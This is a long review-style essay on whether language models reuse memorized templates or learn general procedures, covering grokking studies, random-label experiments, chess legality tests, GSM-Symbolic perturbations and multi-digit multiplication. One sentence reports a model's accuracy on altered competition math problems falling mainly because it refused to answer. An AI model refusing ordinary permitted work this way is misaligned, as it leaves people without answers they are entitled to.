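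Queloz and Beckmann make a related argument about the word "pattern-matching". They imagine a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis. She needs to know whether the patterns it matches reflect the causes of the disease or only which words tend to occur together. Learning that the model matches patterns doesn't help her, because that is true of both its good and bad diagnoses. Queloz and Beckmann argue that critics who separate reliable pattern-matching from the unreliable kind have brought back the distinction between understanding and parroting under another name.

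A critic could reply that the doctor needs only a reliable forecast of the model's errors, and that calling it understanding adds nothing. Queloz and Beckmann answer that past success doesn't provide this forecast for an unusual case, because nobody knows which earlier cases are similar enough to count. This is a good reason to look inside the model, but a weaker reason to call what one finds there "understanding".

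Block's argument about credit works less well for the adders inside language models. Haiku can repeat the school method that people wrote down, but its own method, as far as researchers have traced it, combines a rough estimate with a last digit. Llama adds months using circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Training text contains many sums but presumably few, if any, descriptions of these procedures. Training must have produced them, so at least in these cases the model is not reusing a method it read.

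Both sides have a point. The defenders' answer settles what "retrieval" would include if the word is used broadly, but not how closely a model's pieces are tied to familiar wording, and the critics' predictions depend on how close that tie is.

The answer may also vary within one model. Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members work in parallel with uneven skill. They argue that a correct answer can come from shallow shortcuts while competing signals outweigh a sound procedure. In the Dallas example, the inference through Texas and the stored shortcut both push the model toward Austin, so the answer may not come from just one of them.

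## If a model has room to store every answer, does it store them?

A model with room to store every answer often doesn't do so. Small transformers that could store every answer to an arithmetic task can instead learn a rule that also works on problems they never trained on. Whether this happens depends on the task, the amount of data and the training method.

Storage limits can't rule out a lookup table for tasks with a small set of possible inputs, such as adding numbers of up to five digits. If having room for a table were good evidence that a model uses one, we would have to assume that large models look these sums up.

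### Generalizing long after memorizing

Much of the evidence comes from modular arithmetic. Arithmetic modulo 7 uses only the numbers 0 to 6 and starts again from 0 after 6, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 5 + 4 is 2. Division undoes multiplication. The product 5 × 2 is 10, which becomes 3, so 3 ÷ 5 is 2. When the modulus is a prime number p, there are p × (p − 1) divisions, excluding division by zero, and each has exactly one answer. Researchers can list them all, train a network on some and test it on the rest.

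Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters, not counting embeddings, on division modulo 97. They used half of the 9,312 problems for training. Each number was a single symbol, so the network had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone. It answered almost all the training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it did little better than chance for about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to become almost perfect. They named this delayed generalization grokking.

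The network had more than enough room to store every answer. Each answer is one of 97 possibilities and takes 6.6 bits, so all 9,312 answers take about 61,000 bits. Even at a low capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, the network could store five times that much. For a long stretch of training, it behaved like a lookup table of the training problems, answering those correctly and guessing on the others. It later began to answer the others correctly too, without any added parameters or new data.

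The outcome also depended on the operation. The networks memorized the training equations for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 but did not generalize within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of all equations. The rule is short, so a compact solution exists, but training didn't find it.

The amount of data also made a large difference. Power and colleagues trained models to combine rearrangements of five objects, using 25 to 30% of the problems. In that range, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the typical time to generalize by 40 to 50%, while memorizing the training problems still took only 1,000 to 10,000 steps. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training and unseen problems rose almost together.

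### How long memorizing takes

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye tested whether grokking starts as soon as a model has enough capacity to memorize its training set. They trained two-layer transformers on division modulo each of ten primes from 97 to 139, again using half of the problems for training.

For p = 113, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 problems, and 6,328 of them are used for training. The vocabulary has 115 symbols, including the division and equals signs, so Song and Ye allow log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits per answer, or about 43,300 bits for the training set. At the 0.785 bits per parameter they measured with random labels, storing the training answers should take about 55,000 parameters.

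The results differed across three ranges of model size. The smallest models did poorly on both the training problems and unseen ones. Larger models learned to solve both at the same time. In still larger models, accuracy rose on the training problems first and on unseen problems later, a pattern called grokking.

These ranges did not line up with the capacity estimate. For p = 113 and several other primes, the smallest models to master both halves were slightly below the estimate, so they probably lacked room for even the training answers. In a range of sizes above the estimate, models had that room, yet at least one run in ten at each size generalized without any delay. By about 138,000 parameters, where the capacity is 2.5 times what the training answers need, all ten runs grokked. The shortest delay at that size was only two passes through the training data, so "grokking" in this study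 includes much shorter delays than in the case that Power and colleagues made famous.

Song and Ye explain the pattern by comparing two speeds. A model may have room to memorize its training answers, but if learning the rule takes fewer passes through the data, it learns the rule first. To measure memorization alone, they trained models on random labels containing as many bits as the real answers. For the p = 113 training set, two runs at each size gave these results:

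| Parameters | Capacity compared with the labels | Passes needed to learn 99% of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 92,000 | 1.7 times | more than 30,000 |
| 99,000 | 1.8 times | more than 30,000 |
| 114,000 | 2.1 times | about 11,000 |
| 146,000 | 2.6 times | about 800 |
| 1.5 million | 28 times | 17 |

A model that is nearly full therefore memorizes extremely slowly. Song and Ye fitted a formula to each of the two times, measured in passes through the data:

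time to generalize ≈ 8 × 10⁸ / (p^0.45 × P^1.11)

time to memorize ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

Here P is the number of parameters and f is the share of the model's capacity that the training answers would fill. By the first formula, the model with 114,000 parameters needs roughly 230 passes to learn division modulo 113, compared with the 11,000 passes it took to memorize random labels.

Part of this gap comes from how they scored memorization. They trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, and left it on when measuring training accuracy. Measured with dropout off, memorization was two to fourteen times faster. But even a fourteenfold reduction leaves about 800 passes, more than three times the 230.

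Across the ten primes, the size at which the two times are equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking started. It predicted that size better than capacity alone did, but was typically about 48% too high. The test is partly circular because the time to generalize and the grokking delay come from the same accuracy records.

### The prediction for larger primes

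The number of answers to memorize grows roughly with the square of the prime p, so at a larger p the answers fill more of any given model's capacity and take longer to memorize. According to the fitted formulas, memorizing is slower than generalizing at every model size once p exceeds about 168 (with a wide uncertainty range of 149 to 193), so no size should grok consistently above that point.

The experiments at larger primes partly supported this. All ten runs still grokked at three model sizes for p = 173 and at one size each for 181 and 191. For 193, 197 and 199, Song and Ye tried no size at which all ten runs grokked. The boundary was therefore somewhat higher than 168 but within the stated range.

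The reasoning behind the prediction held up less well. Song and Ye measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, and the curves still crossed at every one, although the formulas allow no crossing there. Grokking also counts as consistent only if every run shows a delay, so the result depends on the number of runs. For p = 197, a model with 3.3 million parameters showed a delay in eight runs out of ten.

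That same model left room unused. It has nearly 18 times the capacity needed for its training answers, yet every run went from fitting the training problems to getting 98% of the unseen ones right within two passes through the training set. Cutting the training set from half of the problems to 40% or less brought consistent grokking back at p = 197, as the theory predicts, because there were fewer answers to memorize.

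### Why a rule can replace stored answers

Once a network answers every training problem correctly, it has little error left to reduce, so it isn't obvious why it would go on to learn a rule. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning* (2024) builds a theory in which a network has separate parts for memorizing and generalizing, and each part learns more slowly the more of the error the other has removed.

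A network that has memorized its training data may still change because of weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The network can keep large parameters only if they reduce its error, so training favors solutions that work with smaller ones. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) applies this to facts that can be inferred from other facts. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 basic facts and 10,000 inferred from them. Memorizing everything takes 11,000 entries, while a network that derives the inferred facts needs at most 2,000, because it stores each basic fact no more than twice. The network memorizes first, since that is quicker, and weight decay then slowly moves it toward the solution with fewer entries. The switch should come sooner when there are more inferred facts for each basic one.

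Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this cause directly in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. After their networks had memorized the training set, they removed weight decay in some runs and held the overall size of the parameters fixed in others. None of these six runs grokked, while all three unaltered runs did. All the networks had the same number of parameters, so capacity can't explain the difference. The experiment was small and covered only one kind of task. Weight decay is also not always necessary, since Power and colleagues produced their most extreme example of grokking without it.

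Studies disagree about how much model size affects when a model shifts from memorizing to generalizing. Under Song and Ye's formula, doubling the number of parameters more than halves the time to generalize. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which uses simpler networks without attention, doubling the size measure shortens the time to the transition by only about 17%, while doubling the data measure cuts it to a quarter. The sizes of these effects evidently depend on the network and the training method.

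### Random answers as a control

A more direct test of whether a model fills a table is to train it on a task it can only solve by memorizing. Maltoni and Ferrara did this in their binary-addition study by also training their transformer on random answers. The transformer had ample room to store the answers to either task. All 16,384 answers, at eight bits each, take 131,000 bits, and the model could store about four times that at 0.785 bits per parameter. Yet it learned addition quickly, without grokking, and had still not memorized all the random answers when training ended.

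They also kept every pair with both numbers between 32 and 95 out of the training set. A table would have no entry for these 4,096 problems, but the model got 93.7% of them right. It had scored 100% when they held out the same number of problems at random, so it relied to some extent on training examples with similar values.

Random labels have a longer history in research on image recognition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with 1.6 million parameters to sort photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. It fit every training label and got 85.75% of new photographs right. They then trained the same network, with the same settings, on the same photographs with random labels. It again fit every training label, but it got 9.78% of new photographs right, no better than chance.

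The network fit random labels, so it had room to memorize its whole training set, yet it generalized when trained on real labels. This counts against a popular explanation of generalization, which holds that a network has to find patterns because it is too small to memorize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network able to represent only simple relationships would have failed to fit the random labels.

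Zhang and colleagues found that random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor, whereas Maltoni and Ferrara's model needed at least 20 times as many passes to memorize random answers. A difference between their tasks may explain this. In binary addition, inputs that differ by a single digit can have unrelated random answers, which Maltoni and Ferrara think made memorizing hard. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that networks started to fit images of pure noise sooner than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images are less alike. A slow start for memorization therefore can't be the only reason that networks generalize.

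When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still classified new photographs better than chance. Their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. One network can store arbitrary answers and learn a general pattern at the same time.

### From small networks to large language models

Training determines which of the solutions within a network's capacity it ends up with. A few counterexamples are enough to show that a network with room for a lookup table doesn't necessarily learn one, whatever its size. The thresholds are less well established. Song and Ye had to recalibrate their predictions for each training setting, and when they varied the number of layers, only 2 of 25 combinations gave a usable comparison. They have not tested their account on ordinary language.

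Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They attribute it to a mismatch in how training error and error on unseen data change with the overall size of the parameters. This suggests that the delay depends on training conditions, though inducing it in experiments doesn't show that it occurs in ordinary training.

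Capacity can also be the deciding factor. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on varying numbers of tasks and found two thresholds. Above the first, memorizing the tasks took longer than forming a general method. The second was probably a capacity limit on how many tasks the model could represent. The paper argues that this is why memorization seems to be limited by learning speed in some experiments and by space in others. The double descent that Morris and colleagues found on web text, where generalization improved once the data exceeded the model's capacity, looks more like a limit on space.

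Large language models train on most of their text only about once, which leaves little chance to memorize it, while these small networks often trained on the same few thousand problems hundreds of times or more. A language model's training text also mixes material that follows rules with arbitrary facts, so the same model may store birth dates but use a general method for addition.

Spare capacity is almost no evidence that a model stores the answers to a particular task. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters could store all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 more than 300,000 times over. But the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in how it represents numbers suggests that it computes these sums at least in part.

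## Which experiments separate template reuse from a general procedure?

The most useful experiments change a problem so that the correct method still works but a stored pattern may no longer fit. A template gives answers only for inputs that match its pattern. A general procedure, such as long multiplication or the rules of chess, works on any valid input, though some inputs need more steps. The two accounts therefore predict different results:

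| Test | If the model reuses templates | If the model follows a general procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Use unfamiliar material | Errors rise with distance from the training data, even on simple rules | The rules hold everywhere |
| Add an irrelevant detail to a problem | The model often works the detail into its answer | The model ignores the detail |
| Trace an answer to training documents | The important documents contain similar problems | The important documents explain or show the method |
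| Build a system that only retrieves | It does about as well as the model | It does much worse |
| Add more steps | Accuracy collapses where stored patterns run out | Accuracy falls gradually as small errors add up |

### Chess positions that nobody plays

Public databases record millions of chess games, so researchers can estimate how familiar a position is without seeing a model's training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, prepared three sets of 500 positions:

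- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Scrambled openings come from ten random moves by each side, and none of them appear in the database.
- Random placements have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The researchers gave each language model a position as a line of text and asked for the best move. The rules are the same in every position, so a model that has learned them as a procedure might choose a weak move in a strange position, but not an illegal one. The table shows the percentage of moves that were legal.

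| Model | Familiar positions | Scrambled openings | Random placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2 | 17.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 72.0 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0 | 79.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100 | 100 | 87.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini chose illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions and 51.6% of random placements, and Claude did so in 2.2% and 72.0%. Claude's 72.0% is partly due to a limit on reply length, because in 40% of the random placements it started by writing out its reasoning and ran out of space. Without those replies, its rate was 54.3%.

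Pleiss and colleagues also used the chess program Stockfish to measure how much value each move lost. In familiar positions, the average loss fell by about 70% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and again by about 70% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. On random placements, it fell by only 9% and then 6%. We would expect this difference if the newer models had mainly stored more patterns. However, letting GPT-5 write out more reasoning steps cut its loss on random placements by 65%.

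The main objection to the experiment is that the side to move was in check in 54% of the random placements but only 0.4% of the familiar positions. A player in check, meaning their king is under attack, must deal with the attack at once, so most moves are illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 chose illegal moves in 21.9% of the random placements with a check (about 59 of 270) and 0.9% of those without (2 of 230). Almost all its illegal moves therefore came from failing to notice a check or to answer it properly.

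For GPT-5 with reasoning, the results therefore look like those of a general procedure with one unreliable step. The results for models that answer immediately point more toward template reuse. Even in positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in scrambled openings to 51.7% in random placements.

Pleiss and colleagues suspect that reasoning mostly helps models exploit what they already know, because its benefit per token was smaller in unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random placement. But a general procedure would also need more steps where the model has no ready answer, so this finding fits both template reuse and a general procedure.

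A transformer trained only on chess did much better at following the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter model to copy Stockfish's moves, much as Ruoss and colleagues had done. They first removed from the training data every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. The model then chose legal moves in 97.2% of new positions with extra pieces, 97.6% of those with two bishops on the same color, and 100% of ordinary positions.

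The quality of its moves fell much further. It picked Stockfish's top move in 56% of ordinary positions but only 30% of those with extra pieces. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it chose a legal move 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish only 2% of the time. The model may have learned reusable rules for how each piece moves, while relying on patterns from ordinary games to choose between moves. The knight boards are a weak test of the rules, though, because Black has only a king and so can never put White in check, and check was the main cause of GPT-5's illegal moves.

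### Tracking the board through random games

*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) tests only whether a neural network can track the position in a chess game, not whether it can choose the best move. Walker and Lyons trained several kinds of network on about 10 million human games. After each move, a network has to give the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it is, which special moves are still available and two move counts. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

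They then tested the networks on games in which both sides choose legal moves at random. These games soon reach positions that people rarely play, so stored human positions would help little. Their largest transformer has about 37 million parameters. Mamba-3, a network that updates a running summary of the game instead of looking back at every earlier move, has 43 million.

| Test games | Transformer | Mamba-3 |
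|---|---|---|
| New games between people | 99.96% | 99.99% |
| Random games, cut to the length of human games | 97.38% | 99.03% |
| Random games at full length | 72.93% | 81.13% |

The results in the middle row favor a general procedure over template reuse. The networks made many more mistakes on random games than on human ones, but still gave the complete position correctly almost every time. Of the positions in the human test games, 22.5% had also occurred in training, but the transformer's accuracy on the others was 99.95%.

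The gap between scores on human and random games also narrowed as the models grew. A transformer with 8 million parameters scored 74% on human games and 39% on random games of the same length, while the larger model's scores differed by less than three percentage points. If the larger model's extra parameters had mainly stored human positions, the gap should not have shrunk this much.

The full-length results are harder to interpret because random games average 328 moves, counting each player's moves separately, while human games average 69. By move 500, the transformer never got every item right, though it got 93% of items right. Some of the mistakes were in the move counts, which go far higher than in a typical human game. One of the other networks got the whole board right 87% of the time but both move counts right only 66% of the time. These errors show that the networks didn't learn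 to count without limit, but they are poor evidence that the networks stored positions.

One objection is that tracking a chessboard takes very little reasoning. For nearly every move, the network only has to copy the piece from its starting square to the target square and empty the starting square. We could call this a procedure or a template with two slots. Every move in the random games, such as d3 to c4, also occurred in training. The experiment is therefore evidence against templates tied to familiar positions, but not against a template so general that it fits any position.

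### Word problems with new numbers and irrelevant details

The best-known test of templates in language models uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into patterns with slots for names and numbers, generated 50 new versions of each, and tested 25 models on them. Most models did better on the original problems than on the new versions, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

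Changing only the numbers in a problem can't separate template reuse from a general procedure, because a template also works with new numbers. If a model solves the bottle problem with 17 crates but fails with 18, it is using something narrower than a template, or it has trouble with the calculation. The researchers mention that some of the original problems may have been in the models' training data.

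The paper also reports large differences between the 50 sets of new versions, each with 100 problems. For Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. But luck alone can produce gaps of this size. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 16 points apart. The expected gap would be smaller if the model always solved some problems and always failed others.

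Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between problems. Only 8 of the 20 had a statistically significant change in accuracy. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although the 2024 paper had said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. When they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

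Długosz and colleagues also varied the worked examples in the prompt for these eight models. For five of the models, the difference between old and new problems was no longer significant under any of the four alternative formats. When the models wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer significantly reduced accuracy. Długosz and colleagues concluded that only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

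This re-test weakens the 2024 result but doesn't overturn it. With only 100 original problems for comparison, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. Długosz and colleagues also tested 20 small models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none of the leading commercial ones.

Irrelevant details provide a better test. Suppose the bottle problem also mentioned that five of the bottles were slightly smaller than the rest. The answer would still be 349, but a model that uses every number in the problem might subtract five and answer 344. In a separate experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added one irrelevant statement to each problem, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. The models kept failing even when the prompt contained solved examples with similar distractions. These failures support the template account for 2024 models, although a model with a general procedure could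 also fail if it selects the wrong numbers.

Newer models are much harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and tested GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the three, collapsed when the problems included irrelevant context. The paper warns against comparing its numbers directly with earlier ones because its prompts were different.

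Other tests also found large differences between models. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) changed the content of cause-and-effect problems and added irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded almost identically in all eight versions of the test. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became much more consistent when it wrote out its reasoning. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), however, every model tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic, including the versions that add one or two reasoning steps.

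*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. The leading closed models kept most of their accuracy, but models with public parameters lost much of theirs, and on some alterations Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 solved no problems. All the models handled changes of wording fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell 52% on average, mainly because it refused to answer. A fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to identify template reuse, and researchers also need to look at how the model fails.

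The results for the strongest models fit a general procedure better than rigid templates. But GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained newer models on problems with irrelevant details. A model could then have learned a more flexible template that allows for such details. New kinds of irrelevant detail would test this better than the original ones.

Researchers can also change a model's internal state and compare the effects on old and new problems. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) identified a pattern of activity in four models that seemed linked to reasoning. Suppressing the pattern reduced accuracy more on the new problems in GSM-Symbolic than on the original ones in GSM8K, and slight suppression improved accuracy on GSM8K a little. The paper takes this to mean that the models solve some of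 the original problems from memory. The result suggests that a model can use both memory and reasoning within one type of task, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning uses templates.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to estimate which training documents contributed to an answer. Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They applied influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much a document raised or lowered the probability of a particular answer, to a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the training text.

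When the models answered factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. They often showed how to solve that type of problem, with a formula or a piece of code, and the same documents tended to influence the models' answers to many problems of that type.

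This is strong evidence against retrieving stored answers to these problems, but weaker evidence against templates, because a document that demonstrates a formula could teach either a template or a general procedure. Templates would be more likely if the influential documents all used the same wording as the question, and a general procedure would be more likely if they expressed one method in several forms, such as text, algebra and code. The code documents suggest a general procedure, but a model could also store a separate template for each form.

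Influence functions are approximations, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens can miss important documents. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing the training data themselves. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained transformers on sequences generated by simple programs. Different kinds of data improved different algorithmic skills. This fits the idea that training builds reusable parts, though it doesn't show that ordinary text has the same effect.

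### Systems that retrieve

Researchers have also built language models that look things up in a store of past text. The best-known is kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) describe in *Generalization through Memorization*. For every position in a collection of text, the system stores the model's internal representation of the preceding words, together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, it finds the stored representations closest to the current one and checks which words followed them. It then combines those words with the model's own prediction:

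p(w) = λ × p_near(w) + (1 − λ) × p_model(w)

Here p(w) is the probability of the next word w, p_near is the share of nearby examples followed by w, with closer examples counting more, and λ sets how much weight the examples get. Adding the nearby examples reduced the codelength from about 4.2 to 4.0 bits per token on a standard test with Wikipedia text, without further training. Similar past passages therefore contain useful information that the model's parameters had not captured.

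Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found that the added store improved prediction but not reasoning. It helped with tasks where recognizing a pattern in the input is enough. It did not help with tasks that require combining several pieces of information, and the system often failed even when it retrieved the right material. This counts against the nearest-match account for those tasks.

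Results from kNN-LM are weaker evidence about templates, because it copies the next word from similar passages and can't retrieve a method and fill in its slots. It also isn't a pure retrieval system, since it uses a trained language model to determine which passages are similar and to make part of the prediction. A system with an explicit library of templates, a simple rule for choosing among them and a calculator would be a fairer test of the template account. If it matched a language model on new problems, templates would be enough to explain the model's success on them.

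### Adding more steps

Multiplication lets researchers add steps without making any single step harder. With the school method, multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16, plus additions in both cases. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but four-digit numbers only 4%.

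If GPT-4 had followed the school method and made independent mistakes at a constant rate, its accuracy should have dropped less. An accuracy of 59% over 9 products means each one is right about 94% of the time, since 0.59^(1/9) ≈ 0.943. Over 16 products, that gives about 39%, ten times the actual result. The additions would lower this estimate, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The drop therefore fits stored partial solutions better than a procedure with a constant error rate. But GPT-4's tokenizer encodes a three-digit number as one token and a four-digit number as two, which may also have made the longer problems harder.

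Dziri and colleagues then checked which calculations the models had seen before. They represented each problem as a graph of intermediate results, in which one partial solution might be the product of two digits and the carry that follows. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues' summary, partial solutions appeared in full in the training data much more often when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched pieces of each problem to pieces they had seen, without learning to combine them systematically. This directly supports the view that models reuse stored pieces, although common pieces may also be easier to calculate.

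Leading models no longer have this problem when they can write out their work. In the test by Mohsenvand described earlier, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, including those of 20-digit numbers. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications. There are about 10⁴⁰ possible pairs of such numbers, so the models can't be retrieving whole products or matching large pieces of the calculation. They must combine small pieces reliably over hundreds of steps, which favors a general procedure even if they have memorized the times tables.

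Models can do far fewer steps without writing anything down. *Think Fast* (2026) tested chains of lookups, in which the result of each lookup determines the next one. The best models were reliable only for chains of five or six lookups. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. We would expect a limit like this from a model that really carries out each step, but the limit doesn't show how general those steps are.

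Models that do write out their reasoning can also struggle with more steps. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gave reasoning models logic puzzles with 50 conditions, then doubled the number. The extra 50 conditions were either new or a renamed copy of the original 50, so a model that noticed the copy could reuse its work. The models did about equally badly on both versions, and their written reasoning showed that they rarely noticed the copy. This looks more like working through the conditions one by one than recognizing familiar structures. But shuffling the conditions also reduced accuracy, although their order doesn't affect the logic. Templates that depend on a certain order would explain this, and so would a general procedure that fails to connect related conditions when they are far apart.
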